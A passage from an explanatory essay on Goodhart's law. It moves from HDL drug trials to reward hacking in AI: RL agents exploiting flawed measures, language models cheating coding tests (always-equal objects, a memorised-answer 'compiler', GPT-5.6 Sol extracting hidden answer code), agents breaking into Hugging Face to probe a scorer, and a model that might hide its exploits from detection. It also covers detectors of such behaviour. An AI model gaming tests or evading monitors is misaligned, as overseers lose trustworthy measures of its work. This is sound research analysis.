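A changed process is more plausible. People can have very high HDL because their bodies handle cholesterol abnormally. Zanoni, Khetarpal and colleagues (2016) studied a rare genetic variant that impairs the receptor through which the liver takes up cholesterol from HDL. Carriers have more HDL cholesterol and also more coronary heart disease. Their high readings reflect slow removal, much as Wadlow's height reflected a disorder. Heavy drinking also raises HDL and brings its own risks. But the Danish study was observational, so it cannot show how much of the excess each cause explains, or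 whether the HDL itself did any damage.

Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) tested what happens when doctors raise HDL deliberately. In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, they randomly assigned 15,067 patients to a statin alone or to the same statin with torcetrapib, which blocks a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL cholesterol by 72 per cent and lowered the harmful LDL cholesterol by 25 per cent. Both changes were expected to help patients, but the trial ended early, with 93 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 59 in the other. Cardiovascular events were also 25 per cent more frequent with torcetrapib.

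Random assignment rules out the noise explanation, because nobody selected the patients for a high reading. Extreme values don't explain the result either, because average HDL rose to a little over 2 millimoles per litre, close to the concentrations at which the Danes had the lowest mortality.

The lack of any benefit looks like causal Goodhart, which a small change at ordinary values can detect. Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, studied a genetic variant that raises HDL by about 0.14 millimoles per litre and leaves other risk factors much the same. If HDL protected the heart as the older studies implied, carriers should have had 13 per cent fewer heart attacks. Across about 21,000 cases and 95,000 controls, they had no fewer. Smoking, obesity and inactivity are associated with both low HDL and heart disease, which would produce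 the correlation even if HDL gave no protection. Selecting people with high HDL would still find healthier people on average. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about reward models, where a non-causal correlation, such as that between an answer's length and its quality, would look much like noise under selection.

A missing causal link explains why torcetrapib failed to help but not why more people died. The drug also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 millimetres of mercury and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. These side effects are the most likely causes of the extra deaths, although the trial could not establish that. Evidence from anacetrapib, a later drug that blocks the same protein, supports this explanation. In a trial of 30,449 patients, anacetrapib roughly doubled HDL cholesterol without raising mortality, and it cut major coronary events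 by 9 per cent, about as much as expected from its effect on other cholesterol.

The trial could also be called a regime change, because torcetrapib raised HDL in a new way that was absent from the population studies. But the small genetic change had no benefit either, so HDL was already a poor target before the drug was introduced. If the company had had such genetic evidence before the trial, it would have had reason to expect no benefit from raising HDL. Only tests of torcetrapib itself could have revealed its effect on blood pressure.

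## Experiments with agents of increasing capability

In the two-route example, an agent switches from its ordinary method to a harmful one once it becomes capable enough. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for such switches in simulated agents. They trained agents on nine flawed measures across four environments, made the agents more capable, and recorded the measure and the goal. Other researchers have since reused some of the environments to test safeguards.

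### Four environments and nine measures

In the traffic environment, the agent controls a few cars on a highway and simulated human drivers control the rest. The COVID agent tightens or relaxes social distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The glucose agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Riverraid agent flies a plane in an Atari game.

Some of the measures include the right quantities but weight them wrongly. Others replace one quantity with another that is supposed to capture the same thing, such as using average speed instead of average commute time. One covers only part of the road.

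| Environment | Flaw in the measure | Did G fall as models grew? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalizes harm to health too little | No | – |
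| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the main test, Pan and colleagues increased the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. G fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell abruptly as the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively, which they call a *phase transition*.

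Larger networks do not always make better agents, so Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways, each in one environment. Training a Riverraid agent for longer improved both M and G at first but then lowered G, although the table shows no fall in G for this kind of measure as models grew. In the traffic environment, letting the agent choose its acceleration more finely lowered G while M stayed roughly constant. In the COVID environment, when more testing gave the agent better information about infections, G fell slightly and M changed little.

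The traffic and COVID results do not fit the idea that an agent switches to harmful behaviour because that behaviour scores higher on M, since M hardly rose. One possible explanation is that many behaviours score about the same on M, and nothing in training favours the ones with a higher G.

### The car that stays on the ramp

The clearest phase transition occurs where cars from a ramp merge onto a highway. The goal is a short average commute, and the measure is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller models merge their cars, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Larger models stop their cars on the ramp and never merge. Highway traffic then flows freely, and average speed rises because the moving cars far outnumber the stopped ones. But the average commute gets longer because the people on the ramp are stuck.

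Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 cars are on a 1,000-metre stretch of highway and one car is on the ramp.

| | Highway cars | Ramp car | Average speed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car merges | 20 m/s | 15 m/s | 19.8 m/s | 51 s |
| The car stops for 10 minutes | 22 m/s | 0 m/s | 21.0 m/s | 72 s |

A stopped car can lower the average speed only so far, because its speed cannot go below zero, but the time it spends waiting can grow without limit. In this example, any wait longer than about two and a half minutes makes the average commute longer than if the car had merged.

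Whether this is a regime change depends on whether stopping the car would have raised average speed for a small model too. If so, the measure was exploitable from the start and the small model failed to find the exploit. If stopping raised average speed only for a model skilful enough to do it well, the harmful strategy came to score higher than the ordinary one as capability grew. Pan and colleagues report what each model learned to do but not what it would have scored with a different strategy, so their results fit both explanations. A missed exploit seems more likely, because braking takes little skill.

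The COVID case looks more like a regime change. The larger model tightens restrictions early, before hospitals fill up, which keeps both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It does worse on political cost, which the measure leaves out, because the public sees strict rules without signs of an outbreak. A smaller model may lack the foresight to time restrictions this well.

In the glucose case, larger models give more insulin, which lowers the patient's health risk but costs more. Pan and colleagues price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger model's treatment costs more even after counting the visits it prevents. The measure omitted cost from the start, so the gradual decline in the goal, G, involved no new process.

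A measure can have an exploitable flaw even where G does not fall as models grow, as in Riverraid. With the penalty for shooting, larger models flew better, survived longer and scored more points, so the measure and the goal improved together. But some agents found a bug that freezes the plane at the start of a level while the game's clock keeps running, which earns a high score for surviving without shooting.

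### Correlations and detectors

A weak link between measure and goal might explain these failures, so Pan and colleagues measured its strength. For a given model size, they took one version of the agent from the first 1 per cent of training and another from when it scored highest on M. They ran each version 30 times and calculated the correlation between M and G across the runs. The correlation was positive in most cases, and after training it was lower but still high.

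This kind of correlation is calculated across runs of one agent. If traffic is light in one run, speed and commute time both improve, whichever strategy the agent follows. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about what happens when the agent changes strategy. It still had some value, because the measures most closely correlated with their goals did no harm. The only negative correlation came from the merging case. If it was already present in the early version of that agent, a designer could have spotted the problem before any car got stuck.

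In many applications nobody can observe G regularly, so Pan and colleagues also tested whether a detector could recognize harmful agents from their actions. The detector compares an unknown agent with a trusted one, a small or medium-sized agent whose performance people have checked. As the unknown agent runs, the detector repeatedly compares the probabilities that the two agents assign to each action in the same situation. A larger difference counts as stronger evidence of a problem. Different versions of the detector measure this difference with one of two standard measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, and use either its average or its range over a run.

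The results below are AUROC scores, which give the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful agent higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Task | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge: acceleration underweighted | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge: speed monitored only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
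| Merge: speed instead of commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck: wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID: political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scores below 60 per cent on at least one task. The best detector for the COVID task is the worst on three of the four traffic tasks, so a developer would have to know what kind of failure to expect before choosing a detector. The samples are also small. The task in the first row has seven harmful agents and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs, so ranking one more pair correctly would raise a detector's score by almost 5 percentage points. More fundamentally, an agent that does better than the trusted one on the goal also acts differently from it.

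The experiments show that abrupt falls can happen, but not how often they happen in practice, because Pan and colleagues designed the flaws themselves. They also tested a limited number of model sizes, with between 10 and 23 agents in each detector task. A fall that looks abrupt between two neighbouring sizes might look gradual if they had tested more sizes in between.

### Whether stronger models exploit measures more

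Most experiments since 2025 have used language models, many of them on programming tasks. In those tasks, M is usually the share of automated tests that the code passes, and G is code that does what the user asked for. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises M in a way that harms G. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey the field and argue that the problem gets worse as models get smarter, but the experimental results are more mixed.

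Some results look like a capability threshold. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems with a flawed test program. One flaw let a model submit an object that counts as equal to anything, so it matched every expected answer. By the end of training, hacks made up 8 per cent of solutions from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 per cent at 7 billion and 65 per cent at 14 billion. Three sizes are too few to show whether the rise between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters is sudden.

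Another training experiment showed no threshold. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a cheap model graded answers against a list of criteria. At first, about 39 per cent of the newly credited criteria were credited wrongly, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points over training at all three model sizes. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports less hacking in larger models, although the rate was still 11.9 per cent at 32 billion parameters under the best conditions tested.

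Comparisons of finished models also disagree. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for programming tasks to contradict the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 76 per cent of one set of realistic software repairs. Newer Claude models, however, cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. On another set of tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 per cent to 1 per cent. Because every pass requires cheating, the flaw in the tests is exploitable from the start, and the experiment cannot reveal a regime change.

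Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the reverse trend. They let agents see tests of individual features but hid tests that combine them. Nearly every model passed the visible tests, but weaker models did worse on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues treat the gap between visible and hidden results as reward hacking, but a weak model would show the same gap if it honestly built each feature and could not make them work together. Some cases were plainly exploits, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up memorized test inputs. The gap also grew with task size, by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend in reward hacking over time across the models it tested, and a decline with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models.

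Differences in training explain part of this disagreement. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut, such as reading an answer from a stray file. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 completed nearly the same share of tasks, 88.5 and 87.9 per cent, but Opus 4.5 never used an exploit, while o3 used one in 11.8 per cent of runs. Two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training differed even more, with exploit rates of 0.6 and 13.9 per cent. The one with the higher rate had learned mainly by reinforcement learning, but their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

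Models also tend to hack more when tasks are harder. When Thaman made the honest work harder without changing the available exploits, Opus 4.5's hacking rate rose from zero to 1.2 per cent and o3's from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent, and no model's rate fell. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found more hacking on harder tasks across most of its models and games.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested this explanation more directly by changing how much reward honest work could earn. During training, models had stopped exploiting a flaw for a while and then started again. Using easier problems kept one of two models from resuming the exploit. Limiting how many correct answers could count towards training made both models resume it sooner.

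Together, these results suggest why capability has no single effect. A stronger model is better at both finding exploits and doing honest work, and it switches to exploits when they have the advantage. When it switches therefore depends on the task as well as the model. The exploitable flaws in Thaman's tasks were there from the start, but the models used them more once honest work became harder. A developer who tests a model only on easy tasks can therefore miss the switch, which harder tasks can trigger even if the model never becomes more capable.

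### How sudden the onset is

In Beigi and colleagues' main experiment, the model's pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86 per cent during training. Its pass rate on the full tests peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent. The flaws were in the test program from the first step, although the fall looks like a change of regime.

A model can suddenly start exploiting a flaw during training even though the flaw itself hasn't changed. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) explains that training reinforces an exploit only if the model already produces it sometimes and the judge rewards it. Suppose the odds of using an exploit start at 1 in 10,000 and double every five steps. The exploit's share of outputs is 0.16 per cent at step 20, 2.5 per cent at step 40, 29 per cent at step 60 and 87 per cent at step 80. No new process begins when the share jumps after step 40, since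 the odds grow at the same rate throughout.

Hard problems speed up this growth. A common training method compares each output with others written for the same prompt, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If a share p of the group earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn nothing, each rewarded output gets a weight of

√((1 − p)/p)

A successful output has a weight of 1 when half the group succeeds and 3.9 when only one output in 16 does. On a hard problem, an exploit is often the only output that earns a reward, so training reinforces it strongly.

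A judge's overall error rate also understates the danger of a flaw that works on many prompts. In experiments in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the judge accepted certain wrong answers at a fixed rate, and models learned to give a wrong answer more often when more prompts shared it. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. A shared error gives the model a strategy it can reuse on other problems, whereas scattered errors behave more like noise.

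In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers planted different biases in a judge, and exploitation began anywhere from training step 68 to step 478. It began sooner when the feature the judge favoured often accompanied good answers early in training. A close early link between measure and goal can therefore help a model discover how to raise the measure without advancing the goal.

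In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's outputs exploit the loophole. A higher initial rate of hacking did not always lead to an earlier onset, and runs with identical settings differed. Even so, a simulator fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the median onset for eight untried set-ups of a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for estimates from five real runs of each set-up.

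This result is consistent with the limits of data from moderate optimization. The simulator learned from runs that tracked how hacking spreads, so its data presumably came from both before and after the hacking began. The result shows that developers can gather such data with less compute by using a smaller model, provided it finds the same loophole.

Asking a model about exploits it does not yet use can also give warning of later hacking. At each stage of training, Beigi and colleagues showed their model the same examples of exploits and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and why. The model's ability to answer all three questions rose about 40 steps before hacking became frequent. Among versions that hacked less than 5 per cent of the time, those with low scores on the questions hacked about 5 per cent of the time 20 steps later, compared with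 37 per cent for those with high scores. The method needs examples of exploits to start from.

Correcting the measure reduced hacking but gave little protection once the flawed measure returned. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model from the flawed tests to the full tests, its hacking rate fell from 40 to 3 per cent. After they restored the flawed tests, the model was hacking frequently again within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to reach that point originally.

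### A score that no longer tracked skill

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June 2026 while testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Task length is how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). Here the measure M is the estimated horizon, and the goal G is the model's real skill at software work.

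METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate depends heavily on how it treats such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
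|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. That method may underrate the model, which might have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating instead leaves no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

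If cheating counts as success, the score has entered a different regime, because cheating now produces many of the successes. The weaknesses in the test environment could be exploited earlier, and METR had already caught other models cheating, but cheating could now affect a larger share of the score. The model's capability may not be the only reason, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects cheating rates.

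In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

METR's standard score can exclude only the cheating that METR detects. A model that hid its exploits better could therefore get a longer time horizon without being more skilled. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

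## Experiments with learned reward models

Researchers wrote most of the flawed measures in those experiments by hand, as formulas or test programs. Developers instead fit a reward model to examples, and its scores are reliable only for outputs that resemble those examples.

The examples are usually pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The standard formula turns a difference in score into the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

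P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(M(B) − M(A)))

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a predicted 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a 3-point lead raises this to 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. If the longest answer in the data has 500 words, two reward models can agree on every pair in the data and still score a 5,000-word answer very differently, because no label depends on that score.

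The answers in the pairs normally come from the model before optimization. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning then use the score to find or produce outputs that this model rarely generates. Wang and colleagues say this moves outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. They add that a single number cannot distinguish all the qualities people care about, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score.

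### A reward model in place of people

To find where a reward model stops being useful, researchers need to know both the goal and the measure at every level of optimization. Scoring the goal with human judges takes a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. Its score was the goal G. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, and the scores of these proxies were the measure M.

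Gao and colleagues used 100,000 synthetic comparisons for the proxies, holding back a tenth for validation. In each pair, they labeled the answer with the higher gold score as better, so the labels contained no random mistakes, unlike those from human judges. Any error in a proxy therefore came from its limited size, limited data or training. The model that wrote the answers had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments. The researchers shifted the scores so that this model's average score was zero before optimization.

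As optimization increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. These formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: G = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: G = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are positive constants that depend on the reward model and its training data, with separate values for each method. In the best-of-n formula, α is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and β determines how fast that gain shrinks. The peak is where the slope is zero:

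α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β) and G = α²/(4β)

The gold score returns to its starting value at d = α/β, which is twice the value of d at the peak and four times the KL divergence. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws. Increasing to 60,000 draws lowers the score only to about 1.16, and a return to zero would take some 200 billion draws.

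For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = exp(α/β − 1) and a return to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues doubt that this formula holds for very small d, because its slope goes to infinity as d approaches zero.

β decreased smoothly as reward models got larger. More training data also reduced the decline, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. There was weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss hold up equally well under optimization, whatever their size and amount of training data. If so, developers can use validation loss to help predict how a reward model will behave when optimized against, at least when the decline is as regular as it was here.

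The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence whether the answering model had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger model gained less from optimization because it started from a higher gold score. These results differ from the sudden switches that Pan and colleagues found in larger agents, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

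### Why the decline is only probably extremal

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, partly by elimination. Normally distributed noise alone cannot make the gold score fall, so the cause must be another kind of noise or another of the four mechanisms. They consider their models too weak for adversarial manipulation, and they expect a causal failure to look much like noise.

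Their example is answer length. If longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model may learn that length is good in itself and keep rewarding it past the point where extra words help. As with the taste for sugar, either form of extremal Goodhart could apply. Quality may follow a single curve that rises with length and then falls, which is model insufficiency. Or the regime may change, because ordinary writers add words when they have more to say, while the optimized model adds them only because longer answers score higher.

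The role of length in this argument is an assumption. In other experiments with the same kind of set-up, Gao and colleagues had seen optimized models write very long answers where people would prefer short ones. But they do not report whether length, or any other feature, accounts for the decline in the gold score, and they did not change one feature while holding the rest of the answer fixed.

They also interpret the difference between the slope of the proxy score and α as the effect of regressional Goodhart, and β as mostly the effect of extremal Goodhart. This interpretation is reasonable, but the fit would be just as good if β came from heavy-tailed errors or from errors that depend on quality, because the formula gives only the average gold score and doesn't show which outputs lowered it.

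### What the forecast shows

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The new gold scores followed the curve the formula predicted. Oddly, the proxy score (the measure) was harder to predict than the gold score (the goal), and they never found a satisfactory formula for it.

In the threshold example, G equals M up to 4, a score that one draw in 30,000 exceeds, and drops by 10 beyond it. Fitting d(α − βd) to the example's values up to n = 1,000 gives a forecast of between 3 and 4 for expected G at n = 60,000, but the true figure is about −4.2. A similar drop in the gold score would have made the gold-score forecast badly wrong too, so that forecast's success is good evidence that there was no such drop within reach of 60,000 draws.

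If the drop came at M = 5.5 instead of M = 4, only about one draw in 53 million would lie beyond it, and it would lower expected G at n = 60,000 by about 0.01. The forecast would have looked just as good, but it would not have revealed the risk from a method such as reinforcement learning, which can make outputs beyond the drop common. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may break down, possibly with abrupt changes, once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model.

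The average score can decline smoothly even if the scores of individual answers change abruptly. In the threshold example, expected G changes smoothly with n although G itself jumps at 4. Averaging over many prompts, each with its own boundary, would smooth the curve further. The forecast is therefore evidence that the average declined at a predictable rate, but it doesn't rule out sharp boundaries for individual prompts.

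### Other shapes of the curve

A rise followed by a fall is only one possible outcome. Khalaf and colleagues show what determines the shape under best-of-n. Rank all outputs of the base model by M, and let u be an output's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If G(u) is the average goal at that position, then

expected G = ∫ G(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, from u = 0 to 1

Best-of-n weights each position u in the ranking by the factor n uⁿ⁻¹. At n = 1 all positions count equally, and at n = 100 the top 0.7 per cent of outputs receive half of the weight. As n grows, expected G depends more and more on the highest-ranked outputs. If G changes direction at most once as M increases, its slopes at the two ends of the ranking determine which shapes the curve of expected G can take. If G rises with M at the bottom and falls at the top, expected G can rise and then fall. If the slopes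 are reversed, expected G can fall and then recover, which Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking".

One of their examples needs no change of process. G is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), a smooth hump that peaks at u = 0.92, scaled to a maximum of 1. Expected G is 0.19 for one draw, 0.68 for 12, 0.27 for 100 and 0.03 for 1,000. If G is instead proportional to u(1 − u), which peaks at the median, two draws give the same expected G as one, and every further draw lowers it. A developer would then see no initial improvement, even though G rises with M over the lower half of the ranking.

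Khalaf and colleagues also tested trained proxies, using AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, to provide the gold score. The proxies had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with 25 per cent label noise in some runs. Each proxy ranked 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the gold score rose and then fell, the researchers could calculate the best n from the scores. When a proxy conflicts with the gold score throughout, it is best to use the original model without optimization. The calculation needs gold scores from across the ranking, so it can find a peak only when the sample already includes outputs beyond it.

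Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares three ways to optimize against a score: training the model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising its prompt. The paper contains no new experiments with language models, but it works through an example with just five possible outputs. The most common output is worthless and makes up half of all draws. The best one has a G of 0.9 and makes up 16 per cent. Two rare outputs, at 3.5 and 0.5 per cent, have a G of 0.4 and 0.1. One flawed measure gives its highest scores to the two rare outputs, and another gives its highest score to the worthless common one. Working out best-of-n from Wahi's figures gives these results:

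| Draws n | Expected G when the measure overrates rare outputs | Expected G when it overrates the most common output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

A modest search mostly finds the best output if the errors lie among rare outputs, and only a larger search finds the errors. If a common output is the one misjudged, harm begins with the second draw. Wahi concludes that error can grow because optimization shifts away from the base distribution, but also because it concentrates on a mistake close to where it started. The position of an error matters more than its size, since a measure that overrates every output by the same amount has a large error, but selecting on it does no harm.

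Changing a prompt can also exploit a measure. Wahi describes a system in which a revised prompt used the vocabulary that an AI judge favoured. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

### A measure with no link to break

A measure that never tracked the goal cannot fail through a change of regime when it is optimized. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a hand-written formula as the measure rather than a learned reward model. The formula rewarded citations, legal terms and length, regardless of whether the answer was right.

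During training, the smoothed measure rose from −0.5 to 1.7. The researchers also recorded a true reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer. This true reward stayed near zero throughout, and by the end its correlation with the measure was −0.02.

Although this line is flat, the model's accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50 to 7 per cent. Before training, the model also answered 40 per cent of the questions incorrectly, for an average true reward of 0.10. Afterwards it gave a usable answer to only 11 per cent, about two-thirds of them correct, for an average of 0.035. Whether performance on the goal stayed flat or fell therefore depends on how the researchers score a missing answer.

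Most answers went missing because the outputs grew too long. The model had to put its answer last and could write at most 256 tokens (short pieces of text). The average output grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half. Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or the limit cut its answers off.

The token limit resembles the circle in Garrabrant's geometric example, because it has no effect until outputs become long. But greater length was not making the answers more accurate even before the limit took effect. On a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy was 50 per cent at training step 15, 44 per cent at step 30 and 33 per cent at step 45, by which point the model had moved only about 0.007 nats from its starting point. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold score improved at first and fell only after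 the model had moved much farther from its starting point. By the small-step test, the legal model's failure is closer to causal Goodhart than to regime change. This evidence comes from a single training run with one choice of weights for the formula.

### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Many developers now train models with a verifier, which accepts or rejects each output, instead of a reward model that gives a graded score. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse what happens when the verifier makes mistakes. Let p be the share of wrong outputs, and let J be the share of right outputs that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. For the group-comparison method of training, their simplest equation is

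dp/dt = −ηJp²(1 − p)²/σ

where η is the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J and the minus sign is positive. If J is above zero, wrong outputs die out, and mistakes by the verifier only slow this down. If J is below zero, wrong outputs take over.

J is the difference between the rates at which the verifier accepts right and wrong outputs, so it doesn't depend on how many of each there are. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that the verifier accepts 10 per cent of the wrong ones and 60 per cent of the right ones. It then rewards 95 wrong outputs and only 30 right ones, but training still makes the model more accurate because J is positive (0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5).

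Rad and colleagues confirmed the reversal by adding random errors to the verifier while training a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. The researchers set the error rates, but they note that in practice both rates may drift as training changes the model.

A drift of this kind can reverse learning even when the verifier stays the same. Suppose the verifier accepts 80 per cent of right outputs, 5 per cent of ordinary mistakes and 95 per cent of outputs that use a rare exploit. At the start, 20 per cent of outputs are right, 0.1 per cent use the exploit and the rest are ordinary mistakes. Rad and colleagues compare training to natural selection, in which types with above-average rewards spread. The basic version of that model multiplies each type's starting share by exp(acceptance rate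 × t), where t is training time, then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

| Training time t | Right outputs | Ordinary mistakes | Exploits | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 79.9% | 0.1% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 91% | 8.5% | 1.0% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.2% | 2.2% | −0.07 |
| 30 | 69% | almost 0% | 31% | −0.15 |
| 50 | 10% | almost 0% | 90% | −0.15 |

Training first removes the ordinary mistakes, which the verifier catches. Most of the remaining wrong outputs are exploits, which the verifier accepts more often than right answers. J therefore turns negative, and accuracy peaks at about 98 per cent. A developer who measured J at the start would find a value of 0.75 and expect accuracy to keep improving.

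### Separating a changed regime from heavy-tailed noise

The gold score could rise and then fall because a feature, such as length, stops helping beyond some point. The cause could also be occasional huge errors scattered among outputs of every kind. Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two other reward models, but that does not rule out such errors in the models Gao and colleagues used. An experiment that changes one feature at a time could show which explanation is correct for those models.

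Researchers would first compare the outputs that win just before the peak with those that win well after it, to see which features changed. If the later winners were much longer, for example, the researchers would take several hundred ordinary answers and write versions of each at 100, 200, 400 and 800 words, adding the kind of material the optimized model adds. They would then score every version on both M and G.

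If the regime changes with length, M and G rise together at first. Beyond a certain length, G falls while M keeps rising for most of the answers. With independent heavy-tailed noise, a few versions would have extremely high scores, but the median M would fall with G. The median matters here because a few huge errors can dominate an average. If G never rises with length, even from 100 to 200 words, the failure is causal.

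This test works only if the researchers pick the right feature. They can avoid that choice by training a second reward model on fresh comparisons from the same base distribution and using it to score the winners. If the first model's errors were scattered, the second would be unlikely to make them on the same outputs, so most of the winners would lose their exceptional scores. If both models extended the same rule too far, the winners would keep those scores. Agreement alone would not prove a change of regime, because two reward models can also share a mistake about ordinary outputs. The length experiment would still have to show that the rule worked at ordinary lengths.

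Under best-of-n, independent noise cannot push the average gold score below that of the unoptimized model, which Gao and colleagues set to zero. Their formula gives negative scores once d exceeds α/β, but only gold scores measured at that distance would be evidence of a cause other than independent noise.

The researchers could also collect new comparisons from the optimized model, retrain the proxy on them and continue optimizing. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a distance d into k equal rounds in this way would raise the final gold score under reinforcement learning by

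βd log k

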